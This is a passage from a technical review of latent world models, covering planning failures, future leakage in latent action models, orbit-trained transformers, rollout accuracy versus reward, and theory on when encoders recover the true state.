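LeWorldModel's planner scores actions by latent distance to the goal, so a latent with the right information can still lead to poor action choices, as the time-index latent would. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines three ways this can happen and measures how often each one does. The table shows its results on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block.

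| Failure | What counts as a failure | LeWorldModel | PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical invariance collapse | The latents rank a physically near frame closer than a far one, until a change of brightness, tint or texture reverses the order | 19.58% | 10.99% |
| Physical distinguishability collapse | A physically far frame has a latent at least as close as that of a near frame | 45.51% | 32.82% |
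| Counterfactual dynamics collapse | Two actions lead to clearly different outcomes, but the predicted latents do not separate them | 14.47% | 7.65% |

A latent unrelated to the state would fail the distinguishability test about half the time, so LeWorldModel's failure rate of 45.51% is close to chance. On the same task, however, Zhu and colleagues' probes recovered the block's location from LeWorldModel's latents almost perfectly, though they could not recover its rotation. The latents contain much of the state but arrange it badly, so "collapse" is a strong word for this problem.

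Zeng and colleagues traced some failed trials to these distances. In one trial, the chosen plan left the block 10.00 cm from the goal, while another candidate brought it to within 1.49 cm. When they encoded the frames that the two plans actually produced, the worse outcome had the lower latent cost, 207 against 345. In another trial, the encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly but the predictor reversed the order, so a better encoder alone would not have fixed the failure.

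PhyLatent adds five losses to LeWorldModel's training. They do the following:

- penalise changes in the latent when only the appearance changes
- train the latents to predict the physical state, which the simulator supplies
- align predicted futures with observed ones
- push apart the predicted results of different actions
- train a network to remove noise from future latents

Planning success rose from 69.67% to 81.67% on Cube and from 79.92% to 86.54% on average over four tasks. Two simpler methods came close to that average in the same evaluation. Inverse dynamics averaged 85.67%, and Sub-JEPA, which applies the Gaussian constraint only within random subspaces of the latent, 86.33%.

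Fewer measured failures also do not always mean better planning. When Zeng and colleagues removed the loss that aligns predicted and observed futures, distinguishability failures on Cube fell from 32.82% to 28.85%, but planning success also fell, from 81.67% to 79.33%. On Reacher, PhyLatent had far fewer distinguishability failures than LeWorldModel but planned no better.

### Latent actions and the background

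The models so far receive the agent's actions during training. Most video comes without any record of actions, and latent action models try to infer them. An inverse dynamics model ψ reads two consecutive observations, o and o′, and outputs a small code z. A forward model φ then predicts o′ from o and z:

z = ψ(o, o′)  and  ô′ = φ(o, z)

Training minimises E‖o′ − ô′‖². The latent z is meant to represent the action, because the forward model can't infer the action from o. But the inverse dynamics model takes o′ as input, so z can also carry parts of o′ directly, a failure called future leakage.

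A small example shows why training favours some leakage. Suppose an observation has two pixels. At each step the action changes one of them by +1 or −1, and the background changes the other by +2 or −2, independently and at random. The code is one number and both networks are linear. A code that records the action leaves an average squared error of 4 from the background, while one that records the background leaves an error of 1 from the action. The code with the lowest reconstruction error therefore contains nothing about the action.

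In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) divide each scene into a part that the agent controls and an exogenous part, such as the background, that changes independently. They prove for linear models that if the exogenous changes affect every direction of the observation space, every code that minimises the reconstruction error depends on the new exogenous state (Proposition 4.2).

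The proof compares two models. Write the code as z = Co + Do′ and the prediction as ô′ = Ao + Bz, and let Π be the projection onto the directions in which Bz can change the prediction. The error splits into two parts:

E‖(I − Π)(o′ − Ao)‖² + E‖Π(o′ − Ao) − Bz‖²

The code z does not affect the part of the error with I − Π. If z is independent of the new background, Bz can't match the changes that the background causes in Πo′, so the other part of the error is at least as large as the variance of those changes, which is positive by assumption. Keeping A and B but setting C = −B⁺A and D = B⁺, where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, gives Bz = Π(o′ − Ao), because BB⁺ = Π. This makes the other part zero, so no model whose code is independent of the new background is optimal.

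The proposition depends on its assumption about every direction. If the background changed by ±0.5 in the two-pixel example, the action would be the larger source of error, and the best code would record only the action. This is possible because the background in that example never affects the pixel that the action changes, a separation that is rare in real video. The proposition also shows only that the background takes up some of the code, not how much.

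Lee and colleagues tested nonlinear models on a 4 × 4 grid in which a square moved through the top three rows while the bottom row held random pixels. As those pixels got brighter, codes trained on reconstruction alone increasingly reproduced them.

### Swapping the robot in the next frame

Lee and colleagues tested LAPA, a published latent action model, on real videos of robot arms from the Bridge V2 dataset. A companion dataset contains the same movements with a different, simulated robot drawn into the scene. They gave the inverse dynamics model the current frame with the original robot and the next frame with the simulated one, then gave the forward model the resulting code and the original current frame. If the code held only the action, the forward model should draw the original robot in its next position.

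The model's prediction was much closer to the substitute frame than to the true next frame. Measured against the true frame, it was 7.3 dB worse than an ordinary reconstruction, or about five times the squared error. Measured against the substitute frame, it was only 1.9 dB worse than the model's ordinary reconstruction of the substitute video. The code evidently carried the new robot's appearance.

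Lee and colleagues then trained the same kind of model from scratch with three remedies. The first adds action labels as a further target for the code. An action label is the same whatever the background, so codes that predict it well have to be similar across backgrounds. The second infers the code from one version of a transition and uses it to predict the other version, so only information shared by both is useful. The third replaces raw pixels with the output of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model that responds less to irrelevant changes. In the table, the leakage score is the prediction's PSNR against the swapped frame minus its PSNR against the true one, so a positive score means the prediction looks more like the swapped frame. The movement error is the share of variance in the robot hand's movement that a linear probe fails to recover from the code.

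| Training | Leakage score | Movement error |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | +0.69 dB | 0.419 |
| With action labels | −3.95 dB | 0.120 |
| With codes from the other version | −3.18 dB | 0.359 |
| With frozen DINOv2 features | −3.36 dB | 0.315 |

All three remedies make the score clearly negative. Only action labels greatly improve the recovery of the movement, which is unsurprising because that model was trained on the quantity the probe measures. Preventing the leak is apparently not enough to make the code a good record of the action. Of the other two remedies, one needs paired versions of the same movement, which are rare outside simulation, and the other needs a pretrained encoder that happens to ignore the right things.

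### Cutting to a different scene

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*. They trained latent action models on a large collection of internet videos, using frozen V-JEPA 2 features instead of pixels. To limit the information each latent action could carry, they made it sparse, added noise to it, or restricted it to a fixed list of values. They also varied the strength of the sparsity and noise, and the size of the list.

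Garrido and colleagues tested whether their models could copy the next frame through the code by joining the beginning of one video to the end of another. At the cut, the past frames don't help predict the next one, so a model can avoid a rise in error only if its code contains the whole frame. The error at least doubled in all six models they tested. For sparse codes with high capacity, for example, a perceptual measure of image difference rose from 0.20 to 0.50. They conclude that none of their models can copy the next frame, perhaps because the videos are so varied.

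Garrido and colleagues' results suggest partial leakage. At the cut, sparse codes had an error of 0.66 with low capacity and 0.50 with high capacity. The error for noisy codes fell similarly, from 0.69 to 0.54. Only the code can bring in information about the new scene, so the high-capacity codes must have carried some of it. The researchers also saw parts of the new scene in the decoded images, at very poor quality.

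The two groups' measurements therefore don't contradict each other. Garrido and colleagues show that a code can't carry an entire unfamiliar scene, while Lee and colleagues show that it can carry the appearance of a robot arm when the rest of the scene stays the same, which takes far less information. The models also differ, since LAPA predicts pixels from fairly uniform robot recordings and Garrido and colleagues predict frozen features of varied videos. Frozen features also stopped the leak in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so the choice of features is a plausible reason for the difference, though neither group ran its test on the other's models.

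Garrido and colleagues write that future leakage is not a problem in practical settings. The swap experiment is a counterexample, since robot recordings are among the main practical uses of these models. However, both tests give the inverse dynamics model a transition that never occurs in normal video, such as a robot changing its body between frames. Garrido and colleagues point out that even a model that copied the next frame at a cut would not necessarily do so in ordinary footage, and the same caution applies to the swap.

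Garrido and colleagues ran a transfer test, which is closer to normal use. They inferred codes from one video, applied them to an unrelated video, inferred codes again from the result and used these new codes to predict the original video. The error was only 3–34% higher than with the original codes. In one example, codes inferred from a man walking left made a flying ball move left. Codes that copy the next frame could also score well on this test, so the result is persuasive only alongside the scene-cut test. Larger codes predicted better but transferred less well. When a small network produced the codes from known robot actions, codes of intermediate capacity gave the best rollouts.

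*CLAW* (2026) proposes a graded measure that could make such results easier to compare. It applies a code from one scene to another scene where the true action is the same, and measures how much worse the prediction gets. The score is zero if the prediction gets no worse and close to 1 if the code is a copy of the original next frame.

Some common checks can't detect leakage. *ReLAP* (2026) reports that interfering with the inferred codes raises the prediction error by 29–100%, which shows that the predictor relies on them, but it would rely just as heavily on copied frames. The same paper also compares each code with the robot's actions over time, which is more informative. On Bridge, a linear map from a code explained 36.0% of the variance in the actions of the same interval and 22.5% for other intervals. The codes therefore contain some information about the action at that moment, but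 a linear map leaves nearly two thirds of the variance unexplained.

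## Accurate prediction and high reward without the underlying dynamics

Developers usually judge a world model by how well it predicts or how much reward an agent earns with it. A model can do well on both measures without having learned the system's dynamics. The clearest tests of this use planetary orbits for prediction and simulated control tasks for reward.

### A transformer trained on orbits

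Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained those shapes with a law of force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that produces them.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and random masses, distances and orbit shapes. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations, spaced a week apart in half the sequences and six months apart in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented a position by its bin numbers, much as a language model represents text by numbered word fragments. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

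The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet stayed still.

### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias of a learning system is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when the data allow several. If the transformer has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should generalise from a few examples according to the state, which here consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues test this as follows:

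1. Choose a random function of the state and compute its value for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained model on those examples.
3. Record the copy's outputs on a fixed set of other inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 different functions, then compare the outputs for pairs of inputs.

They do not score accuracy, because many functions fit the same 100 examples. They check whether inputs with the same state get the same output from each copy. For a system with finitely many states and yes-or-no outputs, this gives two scores:

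respecting state = P(outputs agree | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(outputs agree | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Orbits have continuous states, so the test compares the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same examples. The transformer should give similar outputs for inputs where the oracle does. But it often gave different outputs for very similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

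The definition of a faithful model does not require equal states to have equal latents. Respecting state is close to that missing requirement. A time-index model would probably fail this test because it has many codes for each state, and 100 examples would cover few of them.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly for the force, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between the two bodies. They fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

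They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. To summarise its predictions, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the predictions of an oracle that estimated the force from the most similar true states.

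Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the formulas are weak evidence for this, because each one fits a different random selection of 1,000 predictions from the same procedure. If the predictions are bad, a formula search will mostly fit their errors and can return a different formula each time. The experiment does show that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law.

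It is less clear whether the transformer lacked any representation of the force. Internò and colleagues recovered the force from a frozen model of this kind with a linear probe, and they attributed the poor fine-tuning result to narrow data. That explanation doesn't cover the larger experiment, in which the stars' masses varied. The transformer apparently held much of the information about the force but didn't use it well when learning from new examples.

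### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to two simpler systems, using five types of network. In one, an agent on a line of five positions steps left, steps right or stays put. The other is Othello, with games written as lists of moves. The networks' top predictions were legal every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Their scores for respecting state were much lower, between 0.48 and 0.78 on the line and between 0.56 and 0.70 in Othello.

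The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to output the whole board, the networks often got pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. This is the kind of shortcut that Brodjian and colleagues define, in which a model merges states that its training task doesn't require it to separate.

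The probe's scores can understate what training has taught a network. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.84 for distinguishing boards, higher than the trained one's 0.62, and the two were equal on respecting state. But when both learned to report which player had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so training on games had clearly taught the network something useful about the board.

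### Forces from two positions, ellipses from a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that would make a transformer represent the force. They used a simpler dataset, with one planet orbiting a fixed star and no variation in mass.

They traced part of the failure to the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins have nothing in common until training relates them. In the model released by Vafa and colleagues, a linear map recovered a bin's coordinate from its list with R² of only 0.86, which is a poor basis for computing a distance and then a force. Fewer bins helped most. In experiments on sine waves, which are also the motion of a mass on a spring, the unexplained share of variance followed

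1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training points. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate.

Using the raw coordinates avoided this problem, but small errors built up as the network predicted from its own earlier outputs, until planets fell into the star or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the input positions during training. With the noise level tuned, raw coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

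Finally, Liu and colleagues changed the context length, the number of past positions the transformer receives. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the geometry of the orbit (the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the star).

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
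| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough because Newton's law relates force to acceleration. For a planet of mass 1 and a small time step Δt,

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + F(rᵢ)Δt²

In the update rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + FΔt², the first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the force term adds the deviation from it. Rearranging gives F ≈ (rᵢ₊₁ − 2rᵢ + rᵢ₋₁)/Δt², a linear combination of the predicted position and the two inputs. A linear probe could therefore find the force in any accurate model that keeps all three positions, even if the model never computes the force as a separate quantity. With only two inputs, whether the model computes the force separately hardly matters, since predicting the next position amounts to computing the force.

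The transformer with 100 positions predicted more accurately, so a developer who selected models by prediction error would have rejected the one that represents forces. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. If each coordinate has an error of 0.1, the noise level that worked best in training, a velocity computed from two positions 0.2 time units apart has a typical error of √2 × 0.1/0.2 ≈ 0.7 in each direction. For comparison, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has a speed of 1. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of this error.

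### Is fitting an ellipse a shortcut?

Liu and colleagues write that a curve-fitting model effectively memorises its training distribution, and that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model.

"Memorises" seems too strong. With the star fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and those three determine the position and velocity. A latent that holds all three therefore captures the state by the standard of one-to-one correspondence, as phase and energy do for the spring. It would become a time-index latent only if it stored the planet's place at the start of the recording and a step count, which the transformer does not need to do because it receives the current position.

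The two models should differ when something disturbs the planet. Suppose a push changes its velocity at step 50. The model that receives two positions gets step 51 wrong, but after that both of its inputs lie on the new orbit, so its predictions should be right again. The model that receives 100 positions still has dozens from the old ellipse, and training on undisturbed orbits would not teach it to ignore them. Liu and colleagues likewise speculate that a model based on forces would generalise further.

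The ellipse correctly describes undisturbed orbits, but it is a shortcut if the goal is also to predict the effect of a push. The two-position model has learned only the force around one star of fixed mass, so it could not account for a second star.

### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

Agents act on their environments, so their world models should have more reason to represent the dynamics than a model that only watches planets. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test this with latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of an episode, roll the latent forward H steps using the recorded actions, and compare the result ẑ_H with the latent z_H that the encoder infers from the actual observations:

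LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

A faithful model scores 100% for every H, and a model that always predicts the average latent gets 0. A collapsed latent can also score well, so they probe the latents too.

They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole, it does the same by moving a cart beneath the pole, and in Reacher, it brings the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Each model learned either from the true state or from images, with four training runs per combination. The test data were 1,000 episodes of random actions.

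DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards with image inputs even though their latent rollouts became inaccurate, in some cases within a few steps. *world2vec* reports the same for reward-trained models on its tasks, except on Reacher. The table gives LRC after 10 steps on CartPole. In the last column, the model also received the true velocities whenever it encoded an image.

| Model | True state | Images | Images and velocity |
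|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

LeWorldModel shows that accurate prediction can also come with low reward. When it learned from images, it had by far the best rollouts at this length, but its reward was 151 out of about 1,000, compared with 757 when it learned from the true state. It has no learned policy to rely on, and swinging the pole up takes much longer than 10 steps.

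Random actions may put an agent in situations it never encounters when it chooses its own actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore repeated the test on each agent's own behaviour. LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWorldModel learning Reacher from images, where it levelled off near 70% instead of collapsing.

A low LRC doesn't show which part of a model is at fault. When the researchers combined exact CartPole dynamics with a noisy encoder, the rollouts amplified the encoder's small errors, so LRC fell sharply even though reward could stay high.

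They also tested a single TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters, trained on 30 tasks with the true state as input. Across tasks, reward and LRC after 30 steps were uncorrelated (−0.11, p = 0.56), and on most of the walking tasks the model earned near-maximal reward with LRC close to zero. Reward is therefore a poor guide to rollout accuracy. Better rollouts could still help on a given task, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how far ahead an agent must plan, and these differences could hide such an effect in a comparison across tasks.

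Inaccurate rollouts can also overestimate reward. *Biased Dreams* (2026) finds that rollouts from Dreamer-style latent dynamics drift towards well-supported regions of the latent space, which seem to coincide with successful behaviour. The models consistently overestimated reward during these rollouts, but predicted it accurately when new observations kept correcting the latent state.

### TD-MPC2 without its heads

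TD-MPC2 can succeed even when its long rollouts are poor, because it plans only three steps ahead. Its policy head, a small network that takes the latent as input, proposes actions. Its value head estimates how much reward will follow the third step.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these heads and the one that predicts reward, and kept the encoder and latent dynamics frozen. They replaced the heads with a planner that rolls the latent forward up to 75 steps, decodes each predicted latent into a physical state, and chooses the actions that keep this state closest to the goal. With the planner, agents trained on the true state still scored about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole, as much as with their original heads. Agents trained on images scored only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Both kinds of agent did well on Reacher, because planning one step ahead is enough there.

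The heads evidently compensate for dynamics that are inaccurate over long rollouts. But the new planner needed at least 20 to 50 steps to swing the pole up, far more than TD-MPC2 plans. It also relied on a decoder that was fitted to encoded latents and may be inaccurate on predicted ones. However, the agents trained on the true state passed the same test, so the method can work.

### Velocity is only part of the problem

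The velocity column in the table is from a test of whether poorly encoded velocities explain the weak results from images. With a single input frame, the probes' velocity error rose to about 130% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. Supplying the true velocity cut the error to 1–2% in TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel and improved their rollouts, but reward changed little. DreamerV3 got worse, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest is partly because the velocity reached its encoder but not its latent dynamics during a rollout.

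They also gave the models the full CartPole state after passing it through one to three fixed layers that scramble the numbers without losing information. LeWorldModel solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three. Hidden velocity therefore can't fully explain the failures, because these models received every state variable and still failed when the variables were hard to disentangle.

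### Accurate rollouts and a misleading distance

In the opposite failure, the latent contains the state and the rollouts are good, but the planner can't use them. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where an agent moves around an arena divided by a wall with a door. The agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

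Neither the encoder nor the predictor explained the drop. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with R² = 0.992. Over 75 steps, three times the planner's 25-step horizon, rollouts had only 19% of the error of assuming that nothing moved.

That left the latent distance to the goal, which LeWorldModel's planner minimises. Singh compared it with the true distance:

| True distance | Average latent distance |
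|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Beyond about 80 units, the latent distance barely changes, and past 120 it falls slightly, so moving away from the goal can look like progress. In 26 of the 37 failed trials, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

Singh kept the model frozen and tried two other planning objectives. One measures the distance between decoded positions. The other uses a small network, trained only on the order of frames in recordings, to estimate how many steps separate two frames. The table gives success on the distant goals for Singh's model and for the released LeWorldModel weights. It also gives the extra penalty each objective assigns to goals on the other side of the wall.

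| Planning objective | Extra cost across the wall | Singh's model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | −4% | 26% | 14% |
| Decoded position | 0% | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated steps | +24% | 98% | 34% |

The estimated steps predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded position did, but they accounted for the detour through the door. This objective did much worse on the released weights. The released predictor is less accurate, so its imagined latents differ more from the encoded frames, and the small network gave poor estimates for them. Also training the small network on imagined latents, as in the 34% result, only partly solved this.

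The evidence comes from one environment, with 50 trials per result and one training run per model. The rise from 26% to 98% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 88% and 98% is only five trials. Singh also compared four models and found that those whose latent distances better ranked true distances succeeded more often on distant goals. His claim that less accurate predictors planned better doesn't fit his figures. Of the three models with a published error, the least accurate succeeded in 80% of trials, the middle one in 14%, and the most accurate in 26%.

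You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, explain why average prediction error is a poor guide to planning in general. Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan u, measured as the final latent's distance from the goal, and D̂(u) the cost the model predicts. The planner picks û, which has the lowest predicted cost, while u* is really the best plan. If the two costs never differ by more than g, then

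D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The planner therefore loses at most 2g. Average error on recorded data does not limit g, because a planner also considers actions that lead to situations that the recordings don't contain. One bad plan that the model wrongly scores as excellent is enough to mislead the planner. In their experiments, prediction error on held-out data was essentially uncorrelated with success across training runs. However, the bound treats latent distance as the true cost, so Singh's agents could fail even if g were zero.

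### Models that are good enough for their task

One reply is that a model need only capture what matters for its purpose, as Zhu and Kim argue. On this view, an agent that reliably balances a pole has a good enough model of the pole, whatever its LRC.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this reply a precise form. Planning often uses a function v that says how good each state is, and updates it using the model:

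(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Here π is the policy (the rule for choosing actions), r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy with a function. For example, if two squares of a maze are equally far from the exit, a model may represent them identically without affecting any plan to get out. Grimm and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity should use it to represent differences that affect plans.

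The same theory shows where the reply stops working. Every added policy or function can only shrink the set of acceptable models. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, and with the rewards known, the models that remain vary in at most

|S|(|S||A| − mk)

dimensions. For 10 states and 2 actions, one policy and one function leave up to 190 dimensions. Two policies and ten functions leave none, so only the true dynamics qualify.

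MuZero, which reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and actions but not observations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained MuZero agents on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The models were less accurate at evaluating policies that differed more from the one that had collected the data, which limited how much planning could improve the agent. MuZero still gained from planning, partly because its policy network steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

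An agent with many goals has less freedom. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices alone determine every transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.75 with two sub-goals in a sequence and 0.07 with 101. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to contain any such information. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, so it doesn't directly cover control from images.

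The theorem also leaves open where in the agent the dynamics are. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extract them from the value estimates of agents that have no explicit world model, by searching for the dynamics under which an agent's values for all its goals are consistent with each other. For a Reacher agent trained on only four goal positions, the recovered dynamics were accurate enough to train near-optimal policies for reaching chosen velocities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite this work as a possible explanation for TD-MPC2's success, since its value and policy heads may hold predictive information that its latent dynamics lack. Their head-removal test shows that the agent depends on those heads, but not whether the heads contain the dynamics or only learned responses that work for the task.

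## What makes a model recover the intended structure

Low prediction error and high reward don't guarantee that a model has learned the intended latent structure, so something else in the data or training has to favour it. Theorists have identified conditions under which the intended structure also has the lowest loss. Experimenters have tried changing the loss, the prediction targets and the form of the latent dynamics.

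### Why nonlinear mixing leaves the latents undetermined

The theory grew out of independent component analysis, a method for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, such as single voices from the recordings of several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources aren't Gaussian, their independence is enough to recover them, up to order and scale. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear, as when a camera turns positions into pixels.

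A constraint like SIGReg, which only fixes the distribution of the latents, can't determine the latents themselves. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a spiral that illustrates this. The spiral starts with two independent standard Gaussian variables, plotted as points in a plane, and rotates each point about the origin by an angle of πr², where r is its distance from the origin. A point at r = 0.5 turns by 45 degrees and a point at r = 1 by 180 degrees. Every point stays on its own circle, and the Gaussian has the same density all the way round each circle, so the new coordinates are again two independent standard Gaussians. No test of their distribution can distinguish them from the originals.

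The order of the observations adds the missing information. If the original point moves from r = 1 to r = 1.1 along a straight line from the origin, the spiral turns it by a further 38 degrees, so the transformed point moves about 0.69 instead of 0.1. A loss that penalises large steps between consecutive frames is therefore lower in the original coordinates. Klindt and colleagues list other kinds of structure that earlier theorems rely on, including statistics that change over time, auxiliary variables and interventions.

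### The Gaussian theorem

Their main theorem concerns LeJEPA, a method that trains a JEPA with SIGReg, as LeWorldModel does. It assumes a world with n latent variables z that meet four conditions:

- Each variable evolves independently of the others.
- The distribution of the variables is the same at every time step (stationarity).
- Each step adds noise that doesn't depend on the current value.
- The variables follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

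Together these conditions require the world to evolve as

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between consecutive values.

The encoder receives an unknown nonlinear function of z and outputs a latent h(z) with n numbers. Training minimises E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) standard Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that this loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and that a model reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. Such a latent matches z except for the direction of its axes. They checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, assuming some standard lemmas.

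The proof splits each latent number into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which account for shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of its variance. The correlation between its consecutive values is then

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Since ρ is less than 1, moving variance from the linear part to any other part lowers the correlation and raises the loss. With ρ = 0.9, a linear latent has a correlation of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 per dimension. A latent with half of its variance in the cubic part would have a correlation of 0.81 and a loss of 0.37.

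Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds that meet the other three conditions, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every best latent is linear. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a variable is still monotonic, so it keeps the variable's values in order but may stretch some parts of the range more than others.

The theorem covers an encoder but not latent dynamics that depend on actions, so it leaves out much of what world models do. It requires the latent to have exactly as many numbers as the world has variables, whereas HGN++ uses 32 numbers for a spring that needs two. It also describes the lowest possible loss with unlimited data, not what a training run will reach.

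The mass on a spring violates the conditions too, since its position depends on its momentum and nothing adds noise. Suppose the starting states follow a standard Gaussian distribution in phase space. Over a step of 0.125, a latent variable equal to the position has a loss of 2(1 − cos 0.125) ≈ 0.016, while the slow-feature shortcut, a rescaled version of the energy, has a loss of zero. Minimizing the training objective that recovers the state in the theorem's world would therefore produce the shortcut here.

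The theorem also doesn't show that training avoids a time index. It assumes that the encoder sees only the current observation, which makes the latent a function of the current state and rules out a step counter from the start.

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of Reacher, a two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process that the theory assumes, a linear map from the latents recovered the angles with R² up to 0.95. They then used pairs of frames from recordings of a trained agent, whose angles are not Gaussian. In the best case, with frames eight steps apart, a linear map from the latents recovered the two angles with R² of 0.80 and 0.78, but a linear map from the angles to the latents explained only half of the variance in the latents. The rest was either a nonlinear function of the angles or something else. They suggest collecting data with exploration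 that resembles a random walk, because an agent pursuing a goal visits only a small part of the state space.

### Rewarding simple latent dynamics

Udrescu and Tegmark encountered the relabelling problem in video of a small rocket moving over a fixed background. Their loss, L_recon + α L_pred + β L_nl + γ L_acc, adds three terms to the reconstruction loss, with adjustable weights α, β and γ. U again denotes the latent dynamics.

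| Term | Formula for one time step | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| L_recon | \|xᵢ − dec(enc(xᵢ))\| / \|xᵢ\| | The decoder reproduces the frame |
| L_pred | \|zᵢ − U(zᵢ₋₂, zᵢ₋₁)\| / \|zᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ₋₂\| | U predicts the next latent |
| L_nl | Proportional to \|zᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ₋₂\| times the size of the derivatives of U's Jacobian | U is linear |
| L_acc | Proportional to the size of U(zᵢ₋₂, zᵢ₋₁) − (2zᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ₋₂) | U predicts motion at constant velocity |

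The spring's rule, qᵢ = 1.984 qᵢ₋₁ − qᵢ₋₂, is linear, so L_nl is zero. Relabelling q as z = e^q makes the rule nonlinear, which L_nl penalises. Udrescu and Tegmark first considered penalising the curvature of U, as defined in general relativity, but found it too cumbersome to compute.

The original L_pred had no denominator, and during training the network lowered this loss by shrinking all the latents into a tiny region. Dividing by the distance between the two previous latents fixed this, because shrinking the latents now reduces the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

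The other problem was that an untrained encoder maps the flat sheet of rocket positions to a folded, crumpled sheet. With only two latent dimensions, the sheet can't unfold without parts of it passing through each other. While they overlap, very different frames share a latent, and the decoder has to get at least one of them wrong. This raises the reconstruction loss, which keeps training from reaching the simpler solution.

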